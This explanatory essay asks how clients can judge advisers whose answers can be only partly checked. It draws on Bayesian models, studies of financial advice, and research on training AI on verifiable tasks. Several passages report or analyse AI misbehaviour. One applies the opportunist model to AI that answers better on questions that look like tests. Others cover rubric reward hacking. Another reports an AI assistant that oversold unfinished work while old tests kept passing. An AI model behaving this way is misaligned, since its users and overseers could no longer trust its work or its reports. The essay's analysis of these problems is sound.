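An adviser may have the right skill and not use it, because checking his own work takes effort and he sometimes gains more from a wrong answer than from a right one. If he knows which answers somebody else will check, he can be careful and honest only about those.

Suppose there are two kinds of adviser. The reliable kind is right 95% of the time on all questions. The opportunist is right 95% of the time on questions he expects somebody to check, but only 60% of the time on the rest. A client thinks her adviser is four times as likely to be reliable as to be an opportunist. She then looks at 20 checked answers and finds that 19 were right.

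By Bayes' rule, the client's new odds that the adviser is reliable are her old odds multiplied by how much more likely the record is from a reliable adviser than from an opportunist. Both get exactly 19 out of 20 right about 37.7% of the time, because the opportunist is equally good on checked questions. The ratio is therefore 1, and her odds stay at 4 to 1. They would also stay the same after 190 right answers out of 200, or any other record, because both advisers are equally likely to produce it.

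The record can still rule out an adviser who lacks the skill. The table adds a third kind of adviser, who is right 60% of the time whether or not anyone checks.

| Kind of adviser | Right when checked | Right when unchecked | Client's belief before the record | After 19 right out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 95% | 95% | 40% | About 80% |
| Opportunist | 95% | 60% | 10% | About 20% |
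| Unskilled | 60% | 60% | 50% | About 0.1% |

Before she sees the record, the client should expect an unchecked answer to be right 74% of the time. Afterwards, she should expect 88%. The gain comes entirely from ruling out the possibility that the adviser is unskilled. Since 20 answers have already done that, her expectation will stay at about 88% even if he gets the next thousand checked answers right at the same rate.

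A real opportunist may occasionally misjudge which answers will be checked. If his score on the checked ones slips to 93% as a result, the record will slightly favour the reliable adviser. But the difference is so small that it would typically take about 900 checked answers to favour the reliable adviser by 20 to 1, and few advisers have a record that long.

The client can learn more from evidence outside the record. If the adviser earns a commission on one of the two cars, she has reason to start with worse odds than 4 to 1. If he can't tell which answers somebody will check, as with spot checks, he can't be this kind of opportunist even if he wants to. The arithmetic also applies to an AI system that performs better on questions that look like tests. For such a system, "careful" and "honest" are shorthand for answering equally well whether or not a question looks like a test.

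### How clients read the record

Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2014), in *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation*, studied what clients conclude about an adviser when they can judge only some of the adviser's answers. They recruited 1,274 Australian adults online and showed each of them videos of two financial advisers, played by actors, giving advice on four topics. On each topic, one adviser gave correct advice and the other incorrect advice, and the participant chose which to follow. Each correct choice earned an entry in a draw for A$50.

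The two easy topics were whether to use an inheritance to pay off credit card debt and whether to merge several retirement accounts. On the first, one adviser would recommend paying off the debt, and the other would recommend ignoring it and saving the money. The hard topics were how to choose an index fund, which is a fund that follows the share market, and whether to spread money across many companies. In a pretest with other people, over 90% recognised the good advice on the easy topics. On index funds, the bad advice was to avoid funds with low fees because "you get what you pay for", and between 38% and 48% thought this advice was good.

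After the four topics, participants compared their two advisers on trustworthiness, competence and other qualities. One adviser was right on an easy topic, wrong on both hard ones, and right on the last easy one. Participants rated him about as trustworthy, competent and professional as other participants rated an adviser who had been right all four times. Another adviser was also right half the time, but he was wrong on the easy topics and right on the hard ones. Participants trusted him less than any other adviser except the one who was always wrong.

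The equal ratings need some qualification because participants compared only the two advisers they had seen. The adviser who was right on the easy topics was paired with one who was wrong on them, and the adviser who was always right was paired with one who was always wrong, so no participant compared the always-right adviser with the one who failed on the hard topics. The 2014 measure also counted a tie as a success, which makes two good advisers look more alike.

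*First Impressions Matter* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2018), the final version of the study, keeps the same design and 1,274 participants. Its analysis of the ratings separates ties from outright preferences. In that analysis, the adviser who was always right has a clearly larger lead over his rival than the adviser who was right only on the easy topics has over his, so "just as trustworthy" is too strong. But the main result still holds. When two advisers had each been right twice, participants favoured the one who had been right on the easy topics. They tended to do so even when the hard topics came first and last, so his advantage did not depend on giving correct advice first.

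This preference is understandable. A client who notices an adviser making a glaring mistake, such as telling people to ignore their credit card debt, has good reason to doubt the rest of his advice. The participants judged the advisers on the topics they understood and extended their trust to the topics they didn't, just as the driver does with her car adviser. But the researchers had made the same-skill premise false, and no mistake the participants could recognise would have warned them of this.

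Some clients also make an error that the four-premise argument does not excuse. Advice that a client cannot judge should not change her opinion of the adviser. But she may assume the advice is good because she already likes him, and then like him more for giving good advice. *Learning and Confirmation Bias* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2018) reports a follow-up experiment on how common this is.

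In the model, a clear piece of good advice is three times as likely to come from a good adviser as from a bad one. Suppose a client starts out 60% confident that her adviser is good, then hears four pieces of advice that she can't judge. If she updates correctly, she stays at 60%. If she counts each piece as good because she already leans towards him, her odds triple each time and her confidence rises to 82%, 93%, 98% and then 99%, although she has learned nothing about him. A client who starts at 40% and counts each piece as bad because she leans against him ends up at about 1%. Almost two thirds of the participants made choices that fitted this pattern.

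An adviser could exploit the error by agreeing with a client on simple matters before recommending something complicated. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Financial advice*, Hazel Bateman, one of the researchers, stresses that they showed such manipulation is possible, not that it happens. The setting was also artificial, since the participants risked no money of their own and knew the advisers only from short videos. A real client has more time to notice problems, but also to gain confidence from advice she can't judge.

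Clients may also rely on credentials when they cannot judge an adviser's answers. Before their main experiment, Agnew and colleagues showed 240 people real and invented financial qualifications and asked which suggested that an adviser would give good advice and which suggested bad advice. They scored each qualification by subtracting the number of "bad" choices from the number of "good" ones. "Certified Financial Planner", the leading qualification in Australia, came first with 305. Two invented titles came next, "Master Financial Planner" with 236 and "Qualified Financial Planner with High Designation" with 45.

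In the main experiment, the researchers assigned the real title to some advisers in a way that was unrelated to the quality of their advice. Participants were still about five percentage points more likely to follow an adviser's first recommendation when the title appeared next to his name. The advice itself had a much larger effect, and overall participants chose the good advice 83% of the time. Agnew and colleagues expect credentials to matter more in real life, where good advice is harder to recognise. That is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

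### What an observer can learn from two rivals

Even an observer who makes no errors of reasoning can compare two advisers over many decisions and fail to work out which of them knows more, because nobody sees the results of the options not taken. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically. In each round of its model, one person chooses an option and a rival recommends one. An observer sees the choice, the recommendation and the result of the chosen option. One of the two people knows everything the other knows and more, and the observer has to work out which one.

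One of his examples can be restated with restaurants. Suppose dinner at a diner's usual restaurant is worth 2 to her, and dinner at a new one is worth either 1 or 3. Each evening she chooses between them, and a friend recommends one. Over 300 evenings, they agree on the usual restaurant 100 times and on a new one 100 times, and 80 of the dinners at new restaurants are good. On the other 100 evenings, the friend recommends a new restaurant but she goes to the usual one.

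This record fits two opposite explanations. The friend may be better informed, in which case 80 of the 100 new restaurants the diner refused would have been good, and she should have listened. Or the diner may be better informed, in which case only 40 would have been good, and she was right to refuse. The explanations differ only in how many of the refused restaurants would have been good, and nobody went to those, so another 300 evenings of the same kind would not show which explanation is correct.

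In the restaurant example, both people honestly say what they think is best. Babichenko's main results concern people who care only about being judged better informed, such as a government and an opposition before an election. He mostly studies scoring tests, which give each round a number and pick a winner from the average.

If the person who acts and her rival choose at the same moment, a scoring test can identify which of them is better informed. With two options, she gains the value of her result when the rival has picked the same option and loses that value when the rival has picked the other, so she tries to match the rival, who tries to avoid a match. To keep the rival from exploiting her, she must choose each option less often the more valuable it is. She can do this only if she knows what the options are worth, so a better-informed rival can beat her in the long run.

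The test rewards bad decisions. If one option is worth 9 and the other is worth 1, and both people know it, the one who acts will choose the better option only a tenth of the time. Babichenko proves that, with two options, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed person and guarantee more than half of the benefit of good decisions, and tossing a coin already achieves half.

In practice, an opposition usually responds after the government has acted. Babichenko shows that in general no scoring test can identify the better-informed person when one responds to the other. A test can do so when one option has a known result and the rival speaks first. But if the person who acts goes first and takes the known option, a rival who knows that the other option would have been better cannot prove it.

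Babichenko assumes that one person knows everything the other does, which is rarely true of real advisers, and that both care only about winning. When the two choose at the same time, more complicated tests can also do better than scoring tests, for instance by comparing the two only in occasional rounds and rewarding good results in the other rounds. The theorems therefore show that a long record of choices, recommendations and results may not contain the information the client needs, but they do not show that comparing advisers is hopeless.

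The problem becomes much easier if the two people also have to forecast the result of the chosen option. The observer compares the squared errors of their forecasts over many rounds. The better-informed person will have the smaller errors, and the observer never needs to see how the other option would have turned out. Similarly, a driver who buys model A after one adviser recommended it and another recommended model B could ask both to predict her repair bills. One car's bills depend too much on chance to show much about the advisers, but an organisation that advises thousands of drivers could collect enough forecasts to learn who predicts repair bills better. To conclude that the same adviser is also better at choosing between cars, it would have to rely on the same-skill premise again, though the checked and unchecked questions would be much more alike.

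### When the argument holds

The argument is strongest when the checked questions are a random sample of all the questions and the adviser answers before anyone draws the sample. The checked and unchecked questions then differ only by chance, so he can't be more skilled or careful on one group than the other. If 57 out of 60 randomly chosen answers are right, his success rate on the whole set is probably between about 86% and 98%.

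Random checks are possible even where checking is expensive or needs an expert. A laboratory can test a few honey consignments, and a second mechanic can examine a few of the parts the first one replaced. Random checks do not work where nobody can check any of the answers in time, as with pension advice.

In those cases the client needs separate support for each premise. The car adviser's fuel record should be some evidence about his repair estimates if he takes them from a good register, he earns the same whichever car she buys, and she has counted his record properly, including his failures and leaving out every answer that merely sounded right. If he has no source of repair data, his fuel record mainly shows that he can estimate fuel. If he earns a commission on one of the cars, he could estimate fuel carefully and still give a biased recommendation.

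Advice about a career or a lifelong diet rarely meets all these conditions. A careers adviser may be completely honest and very reliable about entry requirements and starting salaries, which her clients can look up. But she has never seen how her clients would have fared in the jobs they turned down, so her record on salaries gives them little reason to trust her on which career would suit them best.

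## Whether AI trained on verifiable tasks gives better advice on others

An AI system's success in mathematics is a poor reason to trust its career advice. But training on mathematics might improve that advice, for instance by making the system reason more carefully in general. Researchers can test this by training copies of one system in different ways and comparing the results.

### How training with automatic checks works

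Developers start with a "base model", a system that has learned to continue text but not to answer questions. They then collect thousands of problems with known answers. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, used competition problems such as this one: if the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7 are arranged at random to form a four-digit number, what is the probability that it is odd? (The answer is 3/4, because the number is odd unless it ends in 2.) Their training repeats four steps:

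1. The system writes out its reasoning and a final answer for each problem in a batch.
2. A simple program compares each final answer with the known one. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
3. A second model estimates what reward to expect. If it expected 0.3, a right answer counts as 0.7 better than expected and a wrong one as 0.3 worse.
4. The training software adjusts the system to make the better-than-expected answers more likely and the others less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment, so that one lucky batch can't change the system too much.

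Each run went through 60 batches of 1,024 problems, so the program graded about 61,000 answers. A run on mathematics took 2.6 hours on one machine for a small model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model's score on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, rose from 71.6% to 79.8%. Its score on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training problems included almost no programming.

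When developers train a system on programming, the reward is only as reliable as the tests, because code that passes them may still fail on a case they don't cover.

A reward for the final answer also gives no information about which steps were right. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) says credit is hard to assign because this kind of reward arrives only at the end. If two mistakes cancel out, the system gets full marks for both. Developers can reward individual steps instead, but then something has to judge the steps. Flattery does not work on a proof checker, as *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) points out, and this kind of software can check every line of a proof written in a formal language.

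### The verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He calls this the verifier's law. Training is easiest when everyone agrees on what a good answer is, an answer can be checked in seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the results closely track answer quality, and answers can be ranked from better to worse. A system can then go through many rounds of adjustment and learn a lot from each.

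People can also make a task more verifiable by preparing, for example, an answer key or a good set of tests. This takes time, but afterwards anyone can check a new answer quickly. Preparation helps less with other tasks, such as Wei's example "Name a Dutch soccer player", where a list of famous players would help but checking many answers would still take work. Some proposals take far longer to check than to make. Wei notes that anyone can propose the diet "Eat only bison and broccoli", but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

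His explanation is stronger than his evidence for the law. He points out that most AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he says that benchmarks without easy checks struggle to become popular. There would therefore be few solved benchmarks of that kind even if training on hard-to-check tasks worked just as well. "Proportional" is also a figure of speech, since nobody has measured verifiability on a scale that could be used to test the claim.

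Using AI systems as the checkers could extend the law's reach. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that they are generally most accurate at checking the kinds of task they can solve. Some tasks are easier to check than their difficulty suggests, such as Sudoku, where a checker only has to look for repeated digits. Multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) has no such shortcut. So an AI checker is likely to be least reliable on the hard questions where a client most needs one, unless those questions have a shortcut.

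### What "Which car should I buy?" lacks

A maths problem contains every fact needed to solve it, but a question about which car to buy usually doesn't. Suppose a client asks whether to buy car A or car B, without saying how far she drives. Car A costs €3,000 less but uses 6 litres of petrol per 100 kilometres, while car B uses 5. With petrol at €1.80 a litre, car B would save her €216 a year if she drives 12,000 kilometres a year, so she would need about 14 years to recover the higher price. If she drives 40,000 kilometres, she would save €720 a year and recover it in just over four years. Only she knows how far she drives, so nobody else could write an answer key for the question as she asked it.

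A good adviser would ask her. But if every training problem includes all the facts, the system never earns a reward for asking.

The answer also depends on what she values. She may be willing to pay extra for a quieter or less polluting car, and no fact about the two cars determines how much extra is reasonable.

There may be no single right answer either. Six cars might suit her about equally well, and two clients who describe themselves in the same words might need different ones. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) includes a proof that where people disagree about the right answer, no checker that always gives the same verdict on the same answer can be fully accurate. If 100 clients give the same description, and 60 would be better off with a small car and 40 with an estate, a checker that marks "small car" as correct is wrong about 40 of them.

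The question is also hard to settle because outcomes are delayed and there is little to compare them with. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) illustrates the danger of a long delay with thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. Comparison is difficult because the client tries out only one car, whereas a program can grade a thousand different answers to one maths problem.

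A developer can make part of a question about which car to buy verifiable by filling in the facts. "On price and petrol alone, which car is cheaper over eight years at 12,000 kilometres a year?" then has a definite answer that a program can check. Training on thousands of such questions would probably make a system better at the arithmetic in car advice. It would give the system no practice in finding out what a client needs, so any improvement at that would have to carry over from the arithmetic.

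### An experiment on whether skill carries over

Training on checked mathematics usually differs from training on open-ended conversation in both the questions and the kind of reward. If one system gives better answers, either difference could be the reason. Yin and colleagues varied the questions and the reward independently to separate their effects, with 5,000 questions in each run.

The questions came from three collections: competition mathematics; questions with known answers from several fields, mostly science but also business, economics and history; and open-ended requests, such as one for affordable accommodation in Hong Kong. The reward came either from an automatic check of the final answer or from a reward model. The reward model was trained on people's preferences and scored the whole reply without access to a known answer.

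The last two columns of the table below give scores for open-ended replies. For Arena-Hard, an AI judge compares the system's replies to 500 requests with those of an early version of GPT-4, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the system wins. AlpacaEval 2 works similarly, but uses 805 requests and adjusts for reply length.

| Training questions | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
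|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Several fields | Automatic check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Several fields | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half open-ended | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
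| Open-ended | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics problems with checkable answers raised the 4-billion-parameter model's Arena-Hard score from 26.5 to 64.2. That is 71% of the improvement from training on open-ended requests, although on AlpacaEval 2 the figure is only 45%. Training on checkable questions from several fields did little better than training on mathematics. Another system, trained on 46 times as many of those questions, scored only 65.0 on Arena-Hard, so the remaining gap does not seem to come from a shortage of checkable questions.

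Yin and colleagues argue that an automatic check doesn't reward the qualities that judges look for in open-ended replies. A reward model does, but only if the questions let replies differ in more than the final answer. That would explain why switching to the reward model made little difference on competition mathematics but a much larger one on the questions from several fields.

Skill also carried over in the other direction. Training on open-ended requests raised scores on MATH500 almost as much as training on mathematics did, though only 4.4% of those requests concerned mathematics or statistics. This result is surprising because Pan and colleagues describe training on human feedback as ill-suited to rigorous reasoning. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned to recognise correct reasoning.

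A simpler explanation for part of the improvement is that the model learned to finish its replies. The base model hit the length limit in 25.6% of its Arena-Hard replies, compared with 3.2% after training on checked mathematics. A model that finishes more of its replies will win more comparisons even if its reasoning is no better. Yin and colleagues argue that reasoning also improved, because reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% of problems to 19.6%, while formatting errors were rare throughout. But they counted answers that collapsed into repetition as reasoning errors, so part of that drop could reflect less repetition rather than better reasoning.

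Results from a different model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, fit the simpler explanation. This model had already learned to follow instructions, and training on checked mathematics raised its Arena-Hard score only from 26.0 to 27.2, while training on open-ended requests raised it to 45.9. However, the mathematics training also raised its MATH500 score by only 3.2 points, so there was less new skill to carry over. Whichever explanation is right, the systems that clients consult have already learned to answer questions, so a jump from 26.5 to 64.2 is a poor guide to how those systems would respond to further mathematics training.

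The scores also depend on the judge. When Yin and colleagues used a different AI judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model trained on checked mathematics scored 32.8 on Arena-Hard instead of 64.2. The model trained on open-ended requests still scored higher, at 40.5. They did not rescore the base model, so the size of the improvement under the second judge is unknown.

Neither judge saw how any decision turned out. A judge can tell whether a reply about accommodation in Hong Kong is clear and seems to meet the request, but nobody followed the advice and reported the result. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on checked mathematics can make a base model's open-ended replies look better to an AI judge, but almost no evidence on whether people who follow the advice end up better off.

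### Written criteria as a reward

Developers can also reward open-ended replies using a rubric, a written list of criteria. A rubric for car advice might require the AI to cover fuel, repairs, insurance and loss of value, ask how far the client drives, and say what would change the recommendation. A judge, usually another AI system, marks the reply against the criteria, and the marks become the reward. This method doesn't require a known answer, and anyone can read the rubric and object to it.

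The system can earn a high reward without giving good advice if the judge makes mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed in which researchers give the judge a known bias and check whether the system learns to exploit it.

A judge that applies every criterion correctly doesn't solve the problem either, because the rubric may leave something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a system won under the rubric but lost when equally capable judges assessed overall quality without it. The rubric rewarded complete coverage more directly than it penalised wordiness, irrelevance and factual errors. Using a stronger judge in training reduced the loss of quality on medical questions from 2.26 points to 0.95. In the car example, a reply that invents a repair cost for each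 model would still satisfy the criterion about covering repairs.

The most encouraging results come from a method that adds criteria to the reward during training. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) first used a fixed rubric to train a small model to write fiction. The model's reward rose almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the original model showed no consistent improvement. They then started with one criterion and added another every 100 training steps. The newest criterion always counts for half of the reward, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compares stories in pairs instead of giving each a mark. A story that beats five of seven others on a criterion earns 5/7 for that criterion.

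This works because a system can often recognise a better story than it can reliably write. The model kept improving for more than 1,000 training steps, and human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The same method raised scores on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, by 14.6%.

The story result is stronger evidence than the HealthBench result. A story is close to an experience good, so a reader's preference is good evidence of its quality. HealthBench scores replies without measuring patients' health, and a reply can seem excellent yet harm a patient who follows it.

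Other researchers have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out randomly chosen criteria each time, so that the system can't rely on any particular one being used. This still can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives priority to criteria that a program can check. In car advice, a program could check the fuel calculation but not whether the recommendation suits the client.

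### Whether hard-to-check tasks will stay hard to check

Ozzie Gooen's *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (2025) argues that AI is improving not only at highly verifiable tasks but also at some that are hard to verify, such as writing simple, maintainable code. Strategic advice is even harder to verify, but he suggests testing an adviser's forecasts, its play in strategy games, and its predictions of what particular experts would conclude after deliberating. Weaker tests include looking for contradictions and checking the calculations behind a recommendation. He adds that advice from humans is also hard to verify, and that people trust many human advisers anyway.

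The comparison with human advisers is fair, but it mainly shows that people may trust human strategists too readily. The programming example is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an experienced programmer can tell whether code is simple by reading it, while nobody can tell how a career will go by reading a recommendation.

Another argument is that many tasks are hard to check only at first. A business plan that nobody can assess today may be much easier to assess in six months, when some of its predictions have come true or failed. Developers could then train AI on these results. People who make this argument accept that it doesn't cover questions that remain disputed for years.

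Ryan Greenblatt takes a more pessimistic view in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026. He found that AI systems often oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't, especially on large tasks and those that a program can't easily check. In one case he asked Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled several jobs at once. Opus wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they tested the old code. In its summary, Opus presented keeping the old versions as a deliberate choice. When he asked directly whether it had made the change, it said it hadn't.

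He suspects the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. If a grader can't tell that part of a job is missing, a system that leaves it out without saying so can score as well as one that does the whole job, or better. Training on weak checks would then cause the overselling, which could get worse as systems become better at producing convincing work.

The evidence for this is limited. Greenblatt relied mostly on his own use of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, often on unusually difficult projects that ran for a long time unsupervised. He says ordinary use probably leads to fewer such problems, and some of his examples may show a lack of ability more than a habit of overselling. He also didn't test the training explanation. Still, he gives specific cases in which a system reported success and he later found the work incomplete, which is stronger evidence than a general impression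 that its answers are poor.

The two sides agree more than they seem to. Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that the problems he saw will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks. But he thinks similar problems will very likely persist where experts often disagree and checking an answer is almost as hard as producing it, a description that fits career advice well.

Waiting for results would help with some advice, but it is slow. Yin and colleagues' training went through 60 rounds, each using answers from the latest version of the system. If developers had to wait six months for results in every round, the same training would take 30 years. They can avoid the wait by using old questions, but only if somebody recorded the results. Waiting also doesn't show what would have happened if the person had decided differently.

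So the optimistic case depends on whether good habits carry over from advice that developers can eventually check to advice they can never check. Researchers could test part of this with a variation on Yin and colleagues' experiment. They could train one copy of a system on forecasts that resolve within months and another on people's ratings, then compare the copies' answers to old questions about ten-year results that neither had read about.

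## How a layperson can judge an adviser without seeing outcomes

Suppose two advisers recommend different pensions to the same client. She can't work out which of them is right, and the result is thirty years away. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked what someone in her position can reasonably conclude. He was partly answering another philosopher, John Hardwig, who had described a layperson's trust in experts as blind. Goldman lists five sources of evidence she might have:

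- the arguments that each adviser gives
- agreement from other experts
- other experts' appraisals of the two advisers, including formal credentials
- the advisers' interests and biases
- their past records

### Arguments

Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" if only experts can tell whether it is true, and "exoteric" if a novice can tell too. A statement about a pension plan's annual fee is exoteric, because the client can look the fee up, while a statement about how much the plan's returns will vary over thirty years is esoteric. Most of an expert's premises are esoteric, and a novice also has trouble judging how strongly they support the conclusion. So she can rarely follow the argument for a recommendation well enough to accept it on that basis.

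If one adviser answers every objection the other raises and gets no answers to his own, Goldman thinks a layperson has some evidence that this adviser knows more, even though she can't tell whether his answers are good. Goldman puts much less weight on quick, smooth replies, because coaching can produce them.

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) argues that even a pattern of successful rebuttals is of little use. In a dispute over climate change, a well-prepared debater can always say something that sounds convincing to a layperson, and he will come across better than a real expert who isn't a skilled debater. This is a serious problem in public disputes, where somebody may pay for good debaters. It matters less when a driver asks two mechanics about a leaking cooler. Neither has rehearsed, so if one of them has no answer to "Why not just replace the gasket?",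 she has some reason to trust him less.

### Agreement between advisers

If ten advisers recommend the same pension, the client has more reason to choose it than if only one does, but possibly not much more. Goldman shows that how much more depends on how likely the other nine would have been to agree with the first adviser if he were wrong.

Suppose a client has no idea which of two pensions is better, and an adviser who is right 80% of the time recommends one. She should put the odds that he is right at 4 to 1. Then a second adviser agrees with him. By Bayes' rule, the client should multiply those odds by the chance that the second adviser would agree if the first were right, divided by the chance that the second would agree if the first were wrong. The table shows this calculation for four invented advisers.

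| Second adviser | Agrees if the first is right | Agrees if the first is wrong | Odds multiply by | Client's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies him every time | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |
| Copies him 40% of the time, right or wrong | 40% | 40% | 1 | 80% |
| Checks his work and catches half his mistakes | 100% | 50% | 2 | 89% |
| Works it out alone and is right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |

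If a hundred advisers copy the first one, their agreement adds no more support for his advice than a single copier's would. Goldman compares them to the followers of a guru, or to people who pass on a rumour. A second adviser's agreement adds support only if she is more likely to agree when the first adviser is right than when he is wrong. She can meet this condition by using separate evidence or by checking his reasoning for mistakes. The client can help by not telling her what the first adviser said.

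Goldman concludes that the larger camp doesn't always deserve more trust. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not want a novice to side with them, because he thinks creationists rely more on a few opinion leaders.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle behind Goldman's argument isn't true in general and that his proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can provide evidence in at least one way. If twenty mechanics all take their own cars to the same colleague, he is probably good, even if they would then believe anything he told them. But their choice is evidence of his general skill, so the client should count it once, when she decides how far to trust him, and not again each time the twenty repeat his advice.

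Outsiders also can't easily tell how independent experts are of one another. Levy points out that scientists rely on one another constantly and usually should. For example, a biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and may ignore a line of research because others in her field have abandoned it. When a critic dismisses a scientific consensus as groupthink, a layperson would need to know the field well to tell whether the scientists had relied on one another too much.

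A lack of independence between opinions can be easier to see with AI advisers. A client who asks one AI system the same question ten times may catch a random error, but not a mistake the system makes every time.

### Credentials, interests and past record

Goldman treats credentials as another kind of agreement. An institution certifies people once they have mastered the methods and beliefs that its examiners consider basic, so a credential shows that the adviser agrees with her field. That is good evidence only if the field's experts know what they are talking about. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals' real expertise was very much in doubt despite their many credentials. The client also has to recognise a genuine credential, but in the Australian research on financial advisers an invented title came second only to the leading real one.

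An adviser's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites 1999 research on published reports about new cancer drugs. Reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, and reports sponsored by drug companies only 5% of the time. This doesn't prove that the money distorted the results, since companies may pay mainly for research on drugs they expect to do well. Either way, a layperson learns very little about a drug when a company-sponsored report on it avoids an unfavourable conclusion, because 95% of such reports do.

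An adviser with no stake in the decision can still be ignorant. A whole field can also share a bias, such as a habit of exaggerating evidence to attract funding, and a second opinion from the same field won't reveal it.

Goldman thinks past record may be the best of the five sources, because a statement that only experts can assess now may later become one that laypeople can check. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can check by looking up. A novice who sees enough such predictions come true can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that the astronomer knows something. She can also rule out luck more easily when there are many possible answers. For example, a doctor who repeatedly picks an effective medicine from tens of thousands is unlikely to be guessing.

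Goldman also uses repairs as an example. Anyone can see that a car runs again, but that doesn't show that the repair was necessary.

When a client cannot see the outcomes that matter, she has to rely on either the adviser's record on other questions, which requires further assumptions, or recommendations. Goldman argues that if some experts have proved themselves on questions novices can check, a novice has reason to trust the people those experts train and the colleagues they vouch for.

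### Fields that offer outsiders no test

In some fields, a layperson may have no way to start this chain of trust. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field "obvious" if an ordinary adult can recognise success in it. Someone who claims to be an expert axe-thrower can prove it with an axe and a target. Nguyen can barely understand what aeronautical engineers say, but he knows that planes rarely crash, so he has reason to trust the profession and the licences it issues.

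A field is "subtle" if outsiders can't test whether someone is an expert in it. Nguyen says he couldn't tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage. An outsider can sometimes get around this by finding a link to an "obvious" field, one whose results anyone can check. Particle physics is subtle, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works.

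Nguyen's "cognitive islands" are fields that are subtle and lack any such link, so only someone with expertise in the field can recognise an expert. He thinks morality and the appreciation of art are likely examples. Fields can be more or less like islands. High finance has tests and links, but they are so obscure that it may work much like an island for a time. He suggests calling such a field a "cognitive swamp".

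Even when a decision is hard to check, the methods behind the advice may be tested elsewhere. Nobody can see today how a thirty-year pension will turn out, but actuaries use similar methods for life insurance, and an insurer that gets them badly wrong may run out of money. Advice about which career will give someone a worthwhile life is much harder to test this way, because there is no result that everyone would accept as showing that an adviser understands what makes a life worthwhile.

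The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that nobody can make use of moral experts, because only people with good moral judgement can recognise a good moral adviser, and those people don't need one. Nguyen replies that hardly anyone is a complete novice about morality, and that partial experts can use help. In one of his examples, a friend takes moments to reach the same conclusions that he would reach in a month, so he can sensibly follow her advice when he has to decide quickly. In another, a friend whose judgement is good wherever he can assess it notices racial insensitivity that he tends to miss.

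This leaves a puzzle. If a client picks advisers because they agree with her, it is hard to see how she could ever find one who is better than she is. Nguyen's answer is that she can also notice how they came to agree. He imagines an academic adviser who keeps challenging his considered views with new arguments. He usually changes his mind, and afterwards his old view looks naive. Since the better arguments keep coming from the adviser, he has reason to think that the adviser knows more. (The adviser might also just be very persuasive, and the client would have trouble telling the difference, because she judges each new argument with a mind that he has already helped to change.)

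Nguyen worries about people whose judgement is bad to begin with. A member of the Ku Klux Klan who looks for a wise moral adviser will probably choose one who makes his judgement worse, and he will then rely on that judgement to choose his next adviser. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. A person can get caught in one while honestly and diligently looking for good advice.

People also can't agree on a public list of experts in an island, a point Nguyen takes from the philosopher Sarah McGrath. People with very different moral views will choose different experts, so they can't settle a dispute by consulting experts.

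### Whether laypeople can apply general criteria

Elizabeth Anderson took a more hopeful view in 2011, when she asked how democracies can depend on scientific experts whom most voters cannot check. As Levy describes her argument, citizens can use a "second-order capacity" to judge the scientists instead of the science. They can look, for example, at whether an expert answers critics, which she counts as a sign of "epistemic responsibility". She accepts that many people currently trust the wrong experts, but thinks they could choose better if they assessed experts' reliability and paid less attention to whether they like what the experts say.

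If Anderson is right, people who disagree about a policy could still agree on how to identify reliable scientists. That would partly address the worry about public lists, though only for questions that science can help answer.

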